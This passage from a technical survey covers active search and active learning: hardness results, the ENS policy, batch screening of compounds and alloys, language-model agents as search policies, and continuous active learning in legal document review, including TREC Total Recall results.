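- A secret set contains 65,536 items, whose labels together identify the positive clump.
- The remaining items are independent of everything else.

Every item outside the clumps has the same 0.54% chance of being positive, so the secret items do not stand out. Identifying the clump takes 32 bits, each encoded by 2,048 secret items in 16 groups of 128. A group has the value 1 if any of its items is positive, which happens half the time, and the bit is 1 if an odd number of groups have the value 1. Knowing the values of 15 groups reveals nothing about the bit, because the sixteenth is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

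The optimal policy can find the secret set before it uses any labels, by feeding hypothetical labels to the model. For every possible set of 16 items outside the clumps, it checks whether labeling all 16 positive would change the probability that an item in a clump is positive. The probability changes only if the set includes one item from each of the 16 groups behind a bit. About 10²⁹⁵ such checks identify the secret set. Labeling that set uses half the budget and reveals the treasure, and the policy uses the other half to collect 65,536 certain positives.

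A faster policy has to guess where the secret set is. Even with 10¹⁰⁰ checks, the chance that any of them includes enough secret items is below 1 in 10⁴⁹. Without such a check, the policy can only label independent items or try clumps at random, which yields at most about 710 positives on average. This is roughly 1% of the optimum, and the share falls toward zero in larger problems of the same kind.

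The theorem assumes that a policy can query the model only for the probability that one item is positive, given a set of labels smaller than the budget. Each query counts as one unit of work. The optimal policy is under the same restriction, so its advantage comes entirely from unlimited computing time. The theorem does not rule out that a policy with access to the model's formula could read the secret set directly from it.

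Additional quick tests do not remove the difficulty. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) considers a searcher who can run k quick tests during each slow one, such as computer simulations during a laboratory experiment. Even if the quick tests were always right, they would help no more than multiplying the budget by k + 1. So a fast policy would still have no guarantee unless k were exponential in the original budget.

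Labeling in batches can also find far fewer positives in the worst case. Drug laboratories can test 96 or more compounds at once, but the chemist must then choose the whole batch before seeing any results. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, construct problems in which the searcher reaches the positives by following a path through a branching tree, and each label shows which branch to take next. Labeling one item at a time follows the path directly, while labeling in batches wastes most labels on wrong branches. In these problems, the best one-at-a-time policy finds more positives than the best batch policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to b / log T, where b is the batch size and T the budget.

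### What the worst cases mean for ordinary data

The secret set depends on a relationship that a nearest-neighbor model cannot represent. In such a model, a label affects predictions only for similar items, so scattered items cannot jointly encode the location of a distant group. The clumps in the proof of the lookahead theorem are more realistic, because positives in real data tend to resemble each other. That theorem is therefore the more practical warning, though real groups are rarely that uniform.

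Measured gains from looking ahead are much smaller than the theorem allows. When Garnett and colleagues searched for conference papers with a budget of 500 labels, they found 167 positives by looking one step ahead, 180 with two steps, and 187 with three. On a slightly larger version of the same data, Jiang and colleagues found 141 with one step and 155 with two. These are improvements of 8% to 12% over looking one step ahead. They do not show how far any policy falls short of the optimum, which nobody can compute for data of this size.

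Submodular scores, such as those for selecting varied batches of images, suit greedy selection because each choice reduces the value of similar later ones. Active search lacks this property, because finding a positive can make its neighbors more valuable. In the clump example, one positive label raises the probability that each of 999 other items is positive from 0.9% to 100%. Nguyen and Garnett show that the hardness result holds even when each additional positive of the same kind is worth less to the searcher.

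Jiang and colleagues conclude that there is generally little point in requiring more than good measured performance from an algorithm. Their efficient approximation accounts for the whole remaining budget. It has no constant-factor guarantee but does well in screening experiments. They leave open which assumptions about the data would allow a policy to be both fast and provably good.

### Covering every positive in a regular region

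In *Active Covering*, Jiang and Rostamizadeh obtain guarantees by making assumptions about how the positives are distributed. The goal is to label every positive using as few labels as possible. They treat the pool as a random sample and assume that the positives occupy a finite number of connected regions. These regions can have any shape and may also contain negatives, but they cannot be arbitrarily thin, and positives cannot be arbitrarily sparse anywhere in them. The density of negatives must also be bounded. Jiang and Rostamizadeh measure how many more labels each method uses than a searcher who knows the regions in advance and labels everything inside them.

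One algorithm labels a random sample and then repeatedly labels the unlabeled item closest to any positive found so far. Each new positive extends the search through its region. In a pool of n items with D dimensions, the gaps the search must cross within a region are at most of order (log n / n)^(1/D), so it never goes further than that outside the region. The wasted labels therefore lie in a thin layer around the edge, and their number grows roughly as n^((D−1)/D), plus the labels used for the initial sample. If the algorithm measures distances only from positives in the initial sample, the waste grows as n^(D/(D+1)). Random labeling can waste labels on at least half the pool.

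Ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give about 320 wasted labels for the active method on 100,000 items in two dimensions, and about 2,150 for the version that uses only the initial positives. In ten dimensions the figures are about 32,000 and 35,000, so most of the advantage disappears. Jiang and Rostamizadeh expect the result to depend on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, which may be far smaller than the number of measurements per item.

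The guarantee is less useful for rare classes, because the initial sample must include a positive from every region. For 95% confidence, one of the theorem's conditions requires a sample of at least 2 ln(80) / p² items, where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, this is about 3,500 items. At the example pool's 0.1%, it is nearly 9 million, about 88 times the size of the pool. The method may work with a much smaller sample, or with a starting set found by keyword search, but it is unlikely to reach a separate region where it has no starting point. The guarantee also does not cover isolated positives, because its assumptions exclude them.

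### Reaching a set number of positives at the least cost

A chemist may need a certain number of active compounds to begin developing a drug, and want to find them with as few tests as possible. Jiang, Moseley and Garnett, in *Cost effective active search*, derive the best policy for this reverse problem. If r positives are still to be found, the expected number of further labels is

C_r(D) = minₓ { 1 + p(x | D) · C_r₋₁(D, x positive) + (1 − p(x | D)) · C_r(D, x negative) }

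with C₀ = 0. Every label costs 1, but only a positive reduces r. Working backwards is harder here because a search for even one more positive could go on missing until the pool runs out.

Greedy choice can be wrong even when only one positive remains to be found. Suppose exactly one of items B and C is positive, with equal chances, and an independent item A has a 0.55 chance. The greedy policy starts with A and needs 1.675 labels on average. Starting with B takes only 1.5, because if B is negative, C must be positive. (The nearest-neighbor model never produces this case, since a negative label cannot raise another item's probability.)

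Jiang, Moseley and Garnett use another secret set and hidden clump to prove that this problem is also hard to approximate. In the worst case, any policy without enormous computing time has an expected cost at least of order n^0.16 times the optimum, where n is the number of items in the pool. For 100,000 items, n^0.16 is about 6, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. This bound grows much faster than the √log n gap between a fast policy and the optimum in the original fixed-budget proof. The new proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about computational complexity.

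## Screening compounds and alloys for rare hits

A drug laboratory may have a library of 100,000 compounds, a protein that a drug should bind to, and money for 500 tests. Chemists call a compound that passes the test a hit. The best search policy takes far too long to compute, and planning only two or three tests ahead leaves out most of what an early test can reveal. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), which accounts for the whole remaining budget but makes a simplifying assumption about how the searcher will spend it.

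### How ENS scores an item

ENS scores each item as if the searcher would label it, see the result, and then spend every remaining label at once. A single final batch is easy to plan. No result can arrive in time to change it, so the best batch is simply the items with the highest probabilities. With ℓ labels left, the score of item x is

score(x) = p(x | D) + p(x | D) · R_ℓ₋₁(D, x positive) + (1 − p(x | D)) · R_ℓ₋₁(D, x negative)

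where R_ℓ₋₁ is the sum of the ℓ − 1 highest probabilities among the other unlabeled items, after the model has taken x's label into account. The searcher labels the item with the highest score, updates the model and scores everything again with one label fewer. The big final batch exists only in the calculation.

Suppose a pool contains six compounds. A has a 0.4 chance of being a hit and B a 0.3 chance, and neither is related to any other compound. The other four, F1 to F4, belong to one chemical family, which has a 0.25 chance of binding to the protein. If the family binds, each member has a 0.8 chance of being a hit, and if it doesn't, none is. Each member therefore starts with a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance. A hit on one member proves that the family binds and raises the others to 0.8, while a miss lowers them to 0.05.

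With three labels left, the result for A changes no other probability, so A scores 0.4 + (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.90. B also scores 0.90. The score of F1 is

0.2 + 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.08

ENS tests F1 first, although A is twice as likely to be a hit. If F1 is a hit, the other two tests go to F2 and F3. If it is a miss, they go to A and B. The choice depends on the budget:

| Labels left | Score of A | Score of F1 | First test |
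|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.08 | F1 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.28 | F1 |

With three tests, ENS finds 1.08 hits on average. The greedy policy tests A, B and one family member and finds 0.90. Two-step lookahead always plans as if two tests remained, so it starts with A, switches to the family on its second test, and finds 1.00.

The two-step result also shows that ENS ignores the searcher's chance to react to later tests. A searcher who starts with A can get 1.00 by using the second test's result to choose the third, but ENS scores A at 0.90 because it assumes that the last two tests happen together. If the probabilities are right, an ENS score can be too low but never too high. It is exact when the labels that remain after the next one are independent, and always exact when only two labels remain.

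With a nearest-neighbor model, ENS takes about as long as two-step lookahead. In Jiang and colleagues' drug tests, pruning removed about 93% of the compounds at each step and cut the time for one experiment from about a day to about an hour.

### How many more hits ENS finds

Jiang and colleagues first tried ENS on 500 points placed at random in a unit square. A point was positive if it lay within 1/4 of the center or of any corner. The search started from the point nearest the center and could request 200 labels. On average, about 98 positives lie around the center and another 98 are split among the four corners.

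Two-step lookahead collected the positives in the center and rarely reached a corner. ENS used many of its first 100 labels along the edge of the central group and in some of the corners, leaving many likely points in the center for later. It found about 40 more positives than two-step lookahead in total. The problem suits ENS unusually well, because a search that stays in the center runs out of positives with about half its labeling budget left.

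The alloy pool is a harder test. It contains 118,678 known alloys, of which 4,746 (4%) can form bulk metallic glasses, which are tougher and more resistant to wear than crystalline alloys. The drug data consist of 120 separate searches. In each search, the positives are the 200 to 1,488 compounds known to have a particular kind of activity, and the negatives are the same 100,000 compounds, which the researchers presumed inactive. They described every compound by a fingerprint, a list of which chemical features it has, and repeated all the searches with a second kind of fingerprint. Every search started from one random positive. The table also includes the search for conference papers from the previous section, now with the result for ENS.

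| Pool | Labels | Greedy | Two-step | ENS | Gain of ENS over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloys | 100 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 4% |
| Alloys | 300 | 273 | 273 | 279 | 2% |
| Alloys | 500 | 450 | 452 | 466 | 4% |
| Alloys | 700 | 633 | 632 | 645 | 2% |
| Alloys | 900 | 798 | 802 | 815 | 2% |
| Compounds, ECFP4 fingerprint | 500 | 289 | 297 | 303 | 5% |
| Compounds, GpiDAPH3 fingerprint | 500 | 255 | 261 | 276 | 8% |
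| Conference papers | 500 | 141 | 155 | 189 | 34% |

For the compounds, ENS found 14 more hits than the greedy policy with one fingerprint and 21 more with the other. Switching the greedy policy from the weaker fingerprint to the stronger one added more, 34 hits, so a chemist may gain more from a better description of the compounds than from a better policy.

Most of the benefit comes from updating the model after every test, which the greedy policy also does. Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on a random sample of about 5,000 labeled compounds and then tested the 500 it ranked highest. This found 189 hits with one fingerprint and 134 with the other, far fewer than the greedy policy found, even though it used more than ten times as many labels. Random choice would find between one and seven hits in 500 tests.

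The gain also depends on how much room for improvement the greedy policy leaves. About nine in ten of the alloys it chose were positive, so even a perfect policy could have found only 10% to 13% more. Of the conference papers it chose, only 28% were positive.

ENS often starts slowly because it explores first. On the conference papers, it was behind the greedy policy for about the first 80 labels. With the ECFP4 fingerprint, it found few extra hits early on and switched from exploring to collecting hits after about 200 tests. On the alloys, ENS had found 89.0 positives after 100 labels when it planned for 900, compared with 94.5 when it planned for 100. A laboratory that might lose its funding halfway should therefore plan for the smaller budget.

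### Testing many compounds at once

A laboratory can lose hits by testing in batches, as the six compounds show. If the chemist must choose three at once, the best batch is A, B and one family member, which yields 0.90 hits on average instead of the 1.08 from choosing one at a time. The batch yields less because the chemist learns of a hit in the family too late to use the other two tests on other family members.

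In the worst cases from the previous section, the loss is a factor of at least order b / log T. For batches of 100 and a budget of 500, b / log T is about 16, but the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search*, measured the loss on ten of the drug searches. Scoring every possible batch is infeasible because there are too many batches, and a single batch of 96 has 2⁹⁶ possible sets of results, so they tried two shortcuts.

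The simpler shortcut builds the batch one compound at a time. After choosing each compound, the program assumes a result for it, updates the model with that result, and chooses the next. The assumed result can be the more likely one, a random draw from the model's probabilities, always a hit, or always a miss. The other shortcut, batch-ENS, repeatedly adds the compound that most increases the expected final number of hits, averaged over 16 or 32 random samples of the batch's possible results.

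| Policy | Batches of 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 269.8 | 268.1 | 257.0 | 240.1 | 208.2 |
| ENS, assuming hits | 295.1 | 269.4 | 210.3 | 185.3 | 148.7 |
| ENS, assuming misses | 295.1 | 293.6 | 280.7 | 269.2 | 241.0 |
| Batch-ENS, 32 guesses | 295.1 | 300.8 | 288.8 | 281.4 | 263.5 |

The figures are average hits in 500 tests. With batches of 100 instead of single tests, batch-ENS found 11% fewer hits and the greedy policy found 23% fewer. These losses are far smaller than the worst case allows. Planning also matters more in batch search than in one-at-a-time search. At batch size 100, batch-ENS found 27% more hits than the greedy policy. With batches of 50, it found more hits in ten rounds than the greedy policy did in 500 rounds of one test each. When a round takes days, the saving in rounds is a much stronger reason to use ENS than a gain of 5%.

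Batch-ENS did slightly better with batches of five than with single tests. An ideal policy would do at least as well testing one item at a time, since it could ignore the results until the batch was complete. Jiang and colleagues suspect that small batches force ENS to explore more, which would mean that ordinary ENS explores slightly too little.

### Why assumed misses spread a batch out

The third row of the table beats the second by a wide margin because assuming a miss pushes later choices away from compounds similar to those already in the batch. Suppose F1 is already in the batch. If the program assumes it is a hit, the hit probabilities of F2, F3 and F4 rise to 0.8 and they fill the next places. In three cases out of four the family doesn't bind, and all four tests are wasted. If the program assumes F1 is a miss, the probabilities for the rest of the family drop to 0.05 and the next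 places go to A and B.

To check this, Jiang and colleagues measured how far apart the compounds in each batch were. The policies that chose more varied batches also found more hits. They also proved that building a batch greedily, assuming each compound already picked is a miss, comes close to maximizing the chance that the batch contains at least one hit. The proof assumes, as pruning does, that a negative label never raises another item's probability of being a hit.

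But finding at least one hit is a different aim from finding as many as possible. In the experiments, the greedy policy got the same results, to the decimal, whether it assumed misses or took the most likely compounds. Assuming misses helped when the program combined it with ENS.

### When the probability model is wrong

Jiang and colleagues warn that planning ahead might hurt if the model is wrong. The greedy policy uses only the current probabilities. ENS also uses the model's predictions of how each label would change the other probabilities, and adds up those changes over the whole remaining budget. A small error about how items are related can therefore become a large error in the score.

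Suppose F1 to F4 are unrelated, each with a 0.2 chance of being a hit, but the model still treats them as a family. ENS starts with F1 as before. If F1 is a hit, ENS uses the other two tests on F2 and F3, each of which the model gives a 0.8 chance, although the real chance is still 0.2.

| Policy | Hits if the family is real | Hits if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two-step | 1.00 | 0.88 |
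| ENS | 1.08 | 0.84 |

The policies that gain the most when the model is correct also lose the most when it is wrong. In this pool the possible gain is three times the possible loss, but in other pools the loss could be larger.

ENS can work with a simple model. All the results in this section so far, apart from the worked examples and the theorems, come from a model that just counts labeled neighbors. Such a model is adequate when similar items tend to share a label, as active compounds and glass-forming alloys evidently do under these descriptions. A chemist with a new kind of molecule and an untested fingerprint has less reason to trust it. Jiang and colleagues leave open how to design a policy that plans ahead and still works when the model is wrong.

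### Learning the search policy

ENS becomes slow on very large libraries. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, trained a small neural network to imitate ENS's choices. The network takes four inputs for each item: its probability, the remaining budget, the total probability of its nearest unlabeled neighbors, and its total similarity to them. Both totals include more neighbors when the remaining budget is larger.

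The training problems were artificial pools in which positives formed clumps of various sizes. If the network had been trained only on searches run by ENS, one mistake could have led to a situation not covered by its training data. The researchers therefore let the network run the searches, recorded what ENS would have chosen at each point, added those choices to the training data and retrained the network. They repeated this 50 times, with three new pools each time.

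The network then searched real pools without further training, with 100 labels for each search.

| Pool | Greedy | ENS | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Alloys | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Compounds, about 100,000 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Compounds, 1.5 million | 11.2 | too slow | 15.5 |
| Compounds, 6.7 million | 36.9 | too slow | 39.8 |

The clothing search started with a single positive, although the positives came from three classes of garment. This resembles the unit square, where a greedy search can exhaust one group without finding the others, and may explain the large gain. On the alloys, the network kept only about half of ENS's already small advantage.

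In the largest library, the network took 37 minutes to choose each compound, compared with an estimated 10 hours for ENS. At those rates, choosing compounds for 100 tests would take about two and a half days with the network and six weeks with ENS.

*Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns its selection rule during the search, whereas a network that imitates ENS applies the same fixed strategy to every pool. The method, temporal difference active learning (TDAL), looks for genes, or combinations of genes, that change a cell in a desired way when altered. It scores each candidate by adding a correction from a second network to the model's probability of a hit. After each round, the second network learns from the number of hits found and an estimate of how many the next choices will yield. The correction can also compensate for errors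 in the model's probabilities, so the method partly addresses the problem of a wrong model.

A search happens only once and provides one training example per round. Zhang and colleagues create more by hiding the results of completed tests, refitting the model without them, and then restoring them to see what difference they make. They also give the estimate of future hits more weight when a round has changed the model's predictions a lot, and no weight when it hasn't changed them. This makes learning easier, but the rule's objective is no longer exactly the largest total number of hits. On eight published screens, TDAL had an average rank of 1.63 among eleven methods and came first on four.

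### Letting language-model agents choose

Language models can bring chemical knowledge to a search before the first test. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCION, a system of cooperating language-model agents that reads the results of each round and revises the strategy for choosing the next batch. The agents receive measured values as well as hits and misses, which helps when a whole batch fails, because the values show which candidates came closest.

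In a test on antibodies, SCION received the results for half of a pool and had to pick the best tenth of the other half. About 37% of its picks were correct, compared with 28% for the best rival agent system and 10% expected by chance. But the test covered only one round and used synthetic feedback, so it did not measure whether revising the strategy helps over a whole search. It also did not compare SCION with ENS or the greedy policy.

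*LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) compares language models with a conventional rule for finding the single best material in a pool, testing one at a time. The conventional rule used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for each material and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. When five open-weight language models chose from the full list of candidates, all of them beat random choice on all four tasks, but the conventional rule was faster than any of them on three. To find the best of 921 alloys for one magnetic property, the conventional rule needed 92 tests on average, while Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest language models in the study, needed 210. Some models also tended to pick materials from certain positions in the list. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly ever picked a material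 listed after the first hundred.

An agent can also do well by remembering published chemistry, without learning from the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite conflicting findings. In one study, shuffling the test results made little difference to the agents, which suggests that they were not using the results. In the other, feedback led to more discoveries than prior knowledge alone. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review that also covers materials discovery, describes selection by language models as at an early stage of validation and calls for tests on unpublished data.

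*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested agents on published experiments. Each agent chose batches of designs to test over three or four rounds, then had to deliver a model that ranked untested designs. To pass, it had to find enough good designs and rank the untested ones well. Agents passed in 51 of 180 trials. The best, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 72% of its trials.

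Even the agents that failed usually beat chance, with second-round batches containing hits at 2.0 to 7.6 times the random rate. Many struggled to find varied hits. In a search for better versions of an enzyme, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 hits, more than the 190 required, but they came from 142 distinct families, short of the required 175. In a search for magnetic alloys whose good designs lay in two separate regions, 9 of the 30 trials never reached the second region. Sonnet 5.5 ranked the untested alloys best in that task but still didn't find enough good ones.

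## Reviewing legal documents with continuous active learning

In a lawsuit, one side can send the other a request for production, which is a demand for documents. The side making the request typically sets the criteria, as Grossman and Cormack (2018) explain in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. One request in the tests below asks for everything about fantasy football and gambling on football. A company that receives a request searches its own files and hands over every document that satisfies it, called a responsive document, unless the document is legally privileged. Unlike a chemist, who can stop testing when the money runs out, the company has to search until it has found nearly everything relevant.

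Under US federal rules, a search need not be perfect, and it can be limited when its burden or expense would outweigh its likely benefit, given the sum in dispute and the importance of the issues. But a lawyer has to certify that the search was reasonable, and the opposing party may well doubt it, since the company has little incentive to look hard for documents that could hurt its case.

Reading every document is seldom possible. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues estimate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that one person reading 300 documents a day, with no days off, would need nine years to read a million. Keyword search is faster but can miss most of the relevant documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents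 on 51 requests and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which probably made the searches look successful.

### Three ways to choose what reviewers read

In technology-assisted review, a model learns from the reviewers' labels which of the remaining documents are likely to be responsive. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three protocols for choosing the documents that reviewers label.

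In continuous active learning (CAL), reviewers always read the documents that the latest model ranks highest, and every label they assign is used to train the next model, so there is no separate training phase.

Simple active learning (SAL) separates training from review. The model first trains by uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale introduced. When more training no longer seems worthwhile, the model ranks the collection one last time and reviewers read down from the top.

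Simple passive learning (SPL) also trains first, but its training documents come from a random draw or the operator's own searches, not from the model's selections. Many vendors sold SAL or SPL tools under the name "predictive coding".

For the football request, CAL worked as follows.

1. A keyword search for "football" or one person's name returned a set of documents, about 17% of them responsive. A random 1,000 of these formed the starting set.
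2. The reviewer labeled all 1,000.
3. A classifier trained on the labels and scored every other document in the collection.
4. The reviewer labeled the 1,000 documents with the highest scores.
5. A new classifier trained on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeated from the scoring step.

The keyword search covered only 49% of the responsive documents. CAL reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents, so it must have found many that contained neither search term. The classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes and scores items by their position relative to it. Its input was a crude record of which four-character fragments appear in each document ("football" contains "foot", "ootb", "otba", "tbal" and "ball").

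CAL is the greedy policy applied in batches. In the drug searches, that policy found many fewer hits when batches were large, but Cormack and Grossman's CAL results improved only slightly when they reduced the batch size from 1,000 to 100. Review order probably matters less when a review has to collect most of the positives anyway, because a responsive document takes the same effort to read early or late.

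### A test on eight matters

The study covered eight matters, as lawyers call cases. Four came from TREC, a series of search evaluations that NIST runs, and used 723,537 documents from the collapsed energy company Enron. The other four, A to D, came from real legal proceedings.

The study used two sets of labels. One set, from earlier human reviews, supplied the answers of a simulated reviewer who made mistakes. The other, a gold standard for measuring recall, came from TREC's adjudicated samples or from the documents the parties produced after a second check. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents the simulated reviewer marked as responsive were responsive by the gold standard. Even with this unreliable reviewer, CAL reached 75% recall in Matter A after the reviewer had labeled 1% of the collection, although some lawyers had argued that a senior partner should label the training documents.

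The last three columns of the table give the effort needed to reach 75% recall, measured in thousands of documents read for training or review. The SAL and SPL figures use the best training-set size for each matter, which a lawyer in a real review could not have known in advance.

| Matter | Documents | Prevalence | CAL | SAL | SPL, random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
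| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 (football) | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

CAL needed the least effort in six matters and tied with SAL in two. Random training took more effort than CAL in every matter, from less than twice as much in Matter C to more than 16 times as much in Matter 203. Passive learning usually improved when all the training documents came from a keyword search, which cut the effort in Matter 203 from 99,000 documents to 16,000. But passive learning did worse with keyword training in Matters B and C, and it never matched CAL.

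Some features of the design may have favored CAL. In the Enron matters, the simulated reviewer's labels came from a 2009 review by Cormack and Mojdeh that used an early form of the same method. In the real matters, a responsive document that the original reviewers never opened counted as non-responsive. The keyword query for Matter B had a measured recall of 99%, which suggests that the original review covered little beyond the keyword hits. These features probably don't explain a sixteenfold difference, but they make the small gaps between CAL and SAL less certain.

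### Why uncertainty sampling matches CAL at only one point

With the best training-set size, SAL came within 2,000 documents of CAL in every matter, but that size is hard to find during a real review.

Uncertainty sampling uses up the documents with middling scores, so when training ends, most of those left have either high or low scores. Reviewers start with the high-scoring documents, and the gain curve climbs steeply. When those run out, the curve bends sharply and becomes almost flat.

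By the bend, SAL's and CAL's reviewers have read much the same likely and doubtful documents in a different order, so the two curves can touch. Before the bend, SAL is behind because it used its early labels on doubtful documents. After the bend, SAL falls behind again because its model has stopped learning while CAL's is still learning.

The position of the bend depends on when training stops. A lawyer who wants 75% recall has to stop training at the training set size that puts the bend at 75%. The next table shows the review effort required at other sizes, again in thousands of documents.

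| Matter | SAL, 2,000 training documents | SAL, 5,000 | SAL, 8,000 | SPL, 2,000 | SPL, 5,000 | SPL, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 237 | 7 | 10 | 284 | 331 | 164 |
| 202 | 34 | 12 | 14 | 47 | 29 | 26 |
| 203 | 43 | 7 | 10 | 521 | 331 | 154 |
| 207 | 55 | 23 | 13 | 103 | 50 | 36 |
| A | 210 | 42 | 12 | 502 | 326 | 204 |
| B | 119 | 10 | 11 | 142 | 41 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
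| D | 60 | 54 | 53 | 55 | 38 | 37 |

Training too little usually adds far more documents to the review than training too much. In Matter 201, stopping SAL's training at 2,000 documents instead of 5,000 raised the total to be reviewed from 7,000 to 237,000, while continuing to 8,000 added only 3,000. A lawyer who always trained SAL on 8,000 documents would have read between 1,000 and 6,000 more than with CAL in seven of the matters, and 35,000 more in Matter D.

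Vendors call the right moment to stop training "stabilization", and they usually estimate it by labeling random samples. The study assumed this moment was known exactly for SAL and SPL and did not count the labels needed to estimate it, so both methods would require more labeling in practice.

With continuous active learning (CAL), lawyers don't have to decide when to stop training the classifier. Each classifier selects only one batch before a new one replaces it, so how well it would have sorted the rest of the collection doesn't matter. Lawyers still have to decide when to end the review, but by then they can see how the rate of responsive documents has fallen from batch to batch.

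Cormack and Grossman also noticed that SAL's classifier was better when trained on documents chosen by uncertainty sampling than on top-ranked documents, as in Lewis and Gale's tests. SAL needs a good classifier because it applies that one classifier to the whole collection, while CAL only has to select a good next batch.

### A version with nothing to tune

The 2014 version of CAL still needed a keyword query that returned enough responsive documents. The 2015 version could start from one relevant document or from the text of the request.

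A classifier cannot learn a boundary from one positive and no negatives. In each round, the program therefore draws a new random sample of 100 documents, treats them as non-responsive while the classifier trains, and then drops them from the training set. At a prevalence of 0.25%, about one sample in five contains at least one responsive document, which is mislabeled for that round but will probably not be in the next sample.

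The first batch contains one document, and each later batch is a tenth larger than the last, rounded up, so the sizes run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, then 13, 15, 17 and upward. By the time a reviewer has read 1,000 documents, the model has trained about 30 times, while the 2014 version trained for the first time at that point. Keeping the batch size at one might train the model faster still, but the program would have to rescore the collection after every label, and its running time would grow with the square of the collection's size.

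The 2015 version also replaced the four-character fragments with words and gave rarer words more weight. The table gives the number of documents needed for 75% recall in the Enron matters, with a range for the three ways of choosing the first document.

| Matter | CAL, 2014 | CAL with word features | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 6,000 | 3,400 | 2,200–2,400 |
| 202 | 11,000 | 9,100 | 8,000–8,300 |
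| 203 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 3,800–4,300 |
| 207 | 11,000 | 9,400 | 8,000–8,200 |

Judging by these figures, switching to words produced more than half of the saving in every matter, though the comparison is rough because the 2014 numbers are given in whole thousands.

*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* also tests the method on 804,401 Reuters news stories with 103 subjects. The method equaled or beat the earlier CAL at nearly every combination of subject and recall level. On a few topics in two older TREC collections with 50 topics each, it found almost nothing beyond the document it started from. A reviewer would notice such a failure at once and could start again from another document, but would get no such warning if the search found many documents of one kind and missed another kind.

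### What happened when others tried to beat it

TREC ran its Total Recall track in 2015 and 2016. Each team's system submitted documents to a server, which immediately returned their official labels. The organizers gave every team a baseline program to start from. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2015), the program was essentially the 2015 version of CAL with its classifier replaced by logistic regression.

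Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) report in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* that no entry in either year of the track consistently reached higher recall than the baseline with less effort. Two of these three researchers had built the baseline, but other teams came to the same view. One team, TUW, changed the baseline's word weights and the number of classifiers, and found the original "extremely strong".

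The main 2016 test used 34 topics, such as bottled water and slot machines, and 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida. In the table, R is the number of relevant documents on a topic, so a perfect system would reach 100% recall after R documents.

| System | Recall after R documents | After 2R | After 4R | When the team would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 86% | 93% | 94.5% |
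| SFSU, automatic | 69% | 88% | 95% | 97% |
| e-Discovery Team, human-guided | 67% | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| Catalyst, human-guided | 51% | 72% | 83% | 74% |

SFSU's small lead did not carry over to the other two collections, one of tweets and one of 2.1 million emails from Illinois governors. Its program also took more than a week on the Illinois emails, while the baseline took several hours.

The e-Discovery Team, a group of lawyers who combined CAL with their own searches, had reported a different result in 2015. In its abstract, published by NIST, the team said it had found relevant documents faster and more precisely than the automatic systems on all 30 of that year's topics. The 2016 results partly support this claim. Three other assessors relabeled a sample of 50 documents per topic. By their majority vote, the team had 66% recall after R documents, compared with 59% for the baseline.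 Recall was equal at 2R, and by 4R the baseline led by 83% to 79%. Skilled searchers may therefore be faster at first but less effective than the automatic method at finding the last relevant documents. Even the early lead is uncertain, because human-guided teams could read documents without submitting them, and some did not report all their reading.

The baseline's recall was slightly higher for documents the assessors had marked as key than for relevant documents in general. Some lawyers had suspected that automatic systems reach high recall by collecting routine documents and missing the important ones.

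Disagreement between assessors may explain why no participant did clearly better than the rest. Measured against any one of the three extra assessors, even the best systems reached only about 70% recall. Grossman and colleagues point out that if only 70% of the documents an assessor marks as relevant really are, a perfect system will appear to have 70% recall. Errors of that size could hide small but real improvements on the baseline.

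### The case for random training documents

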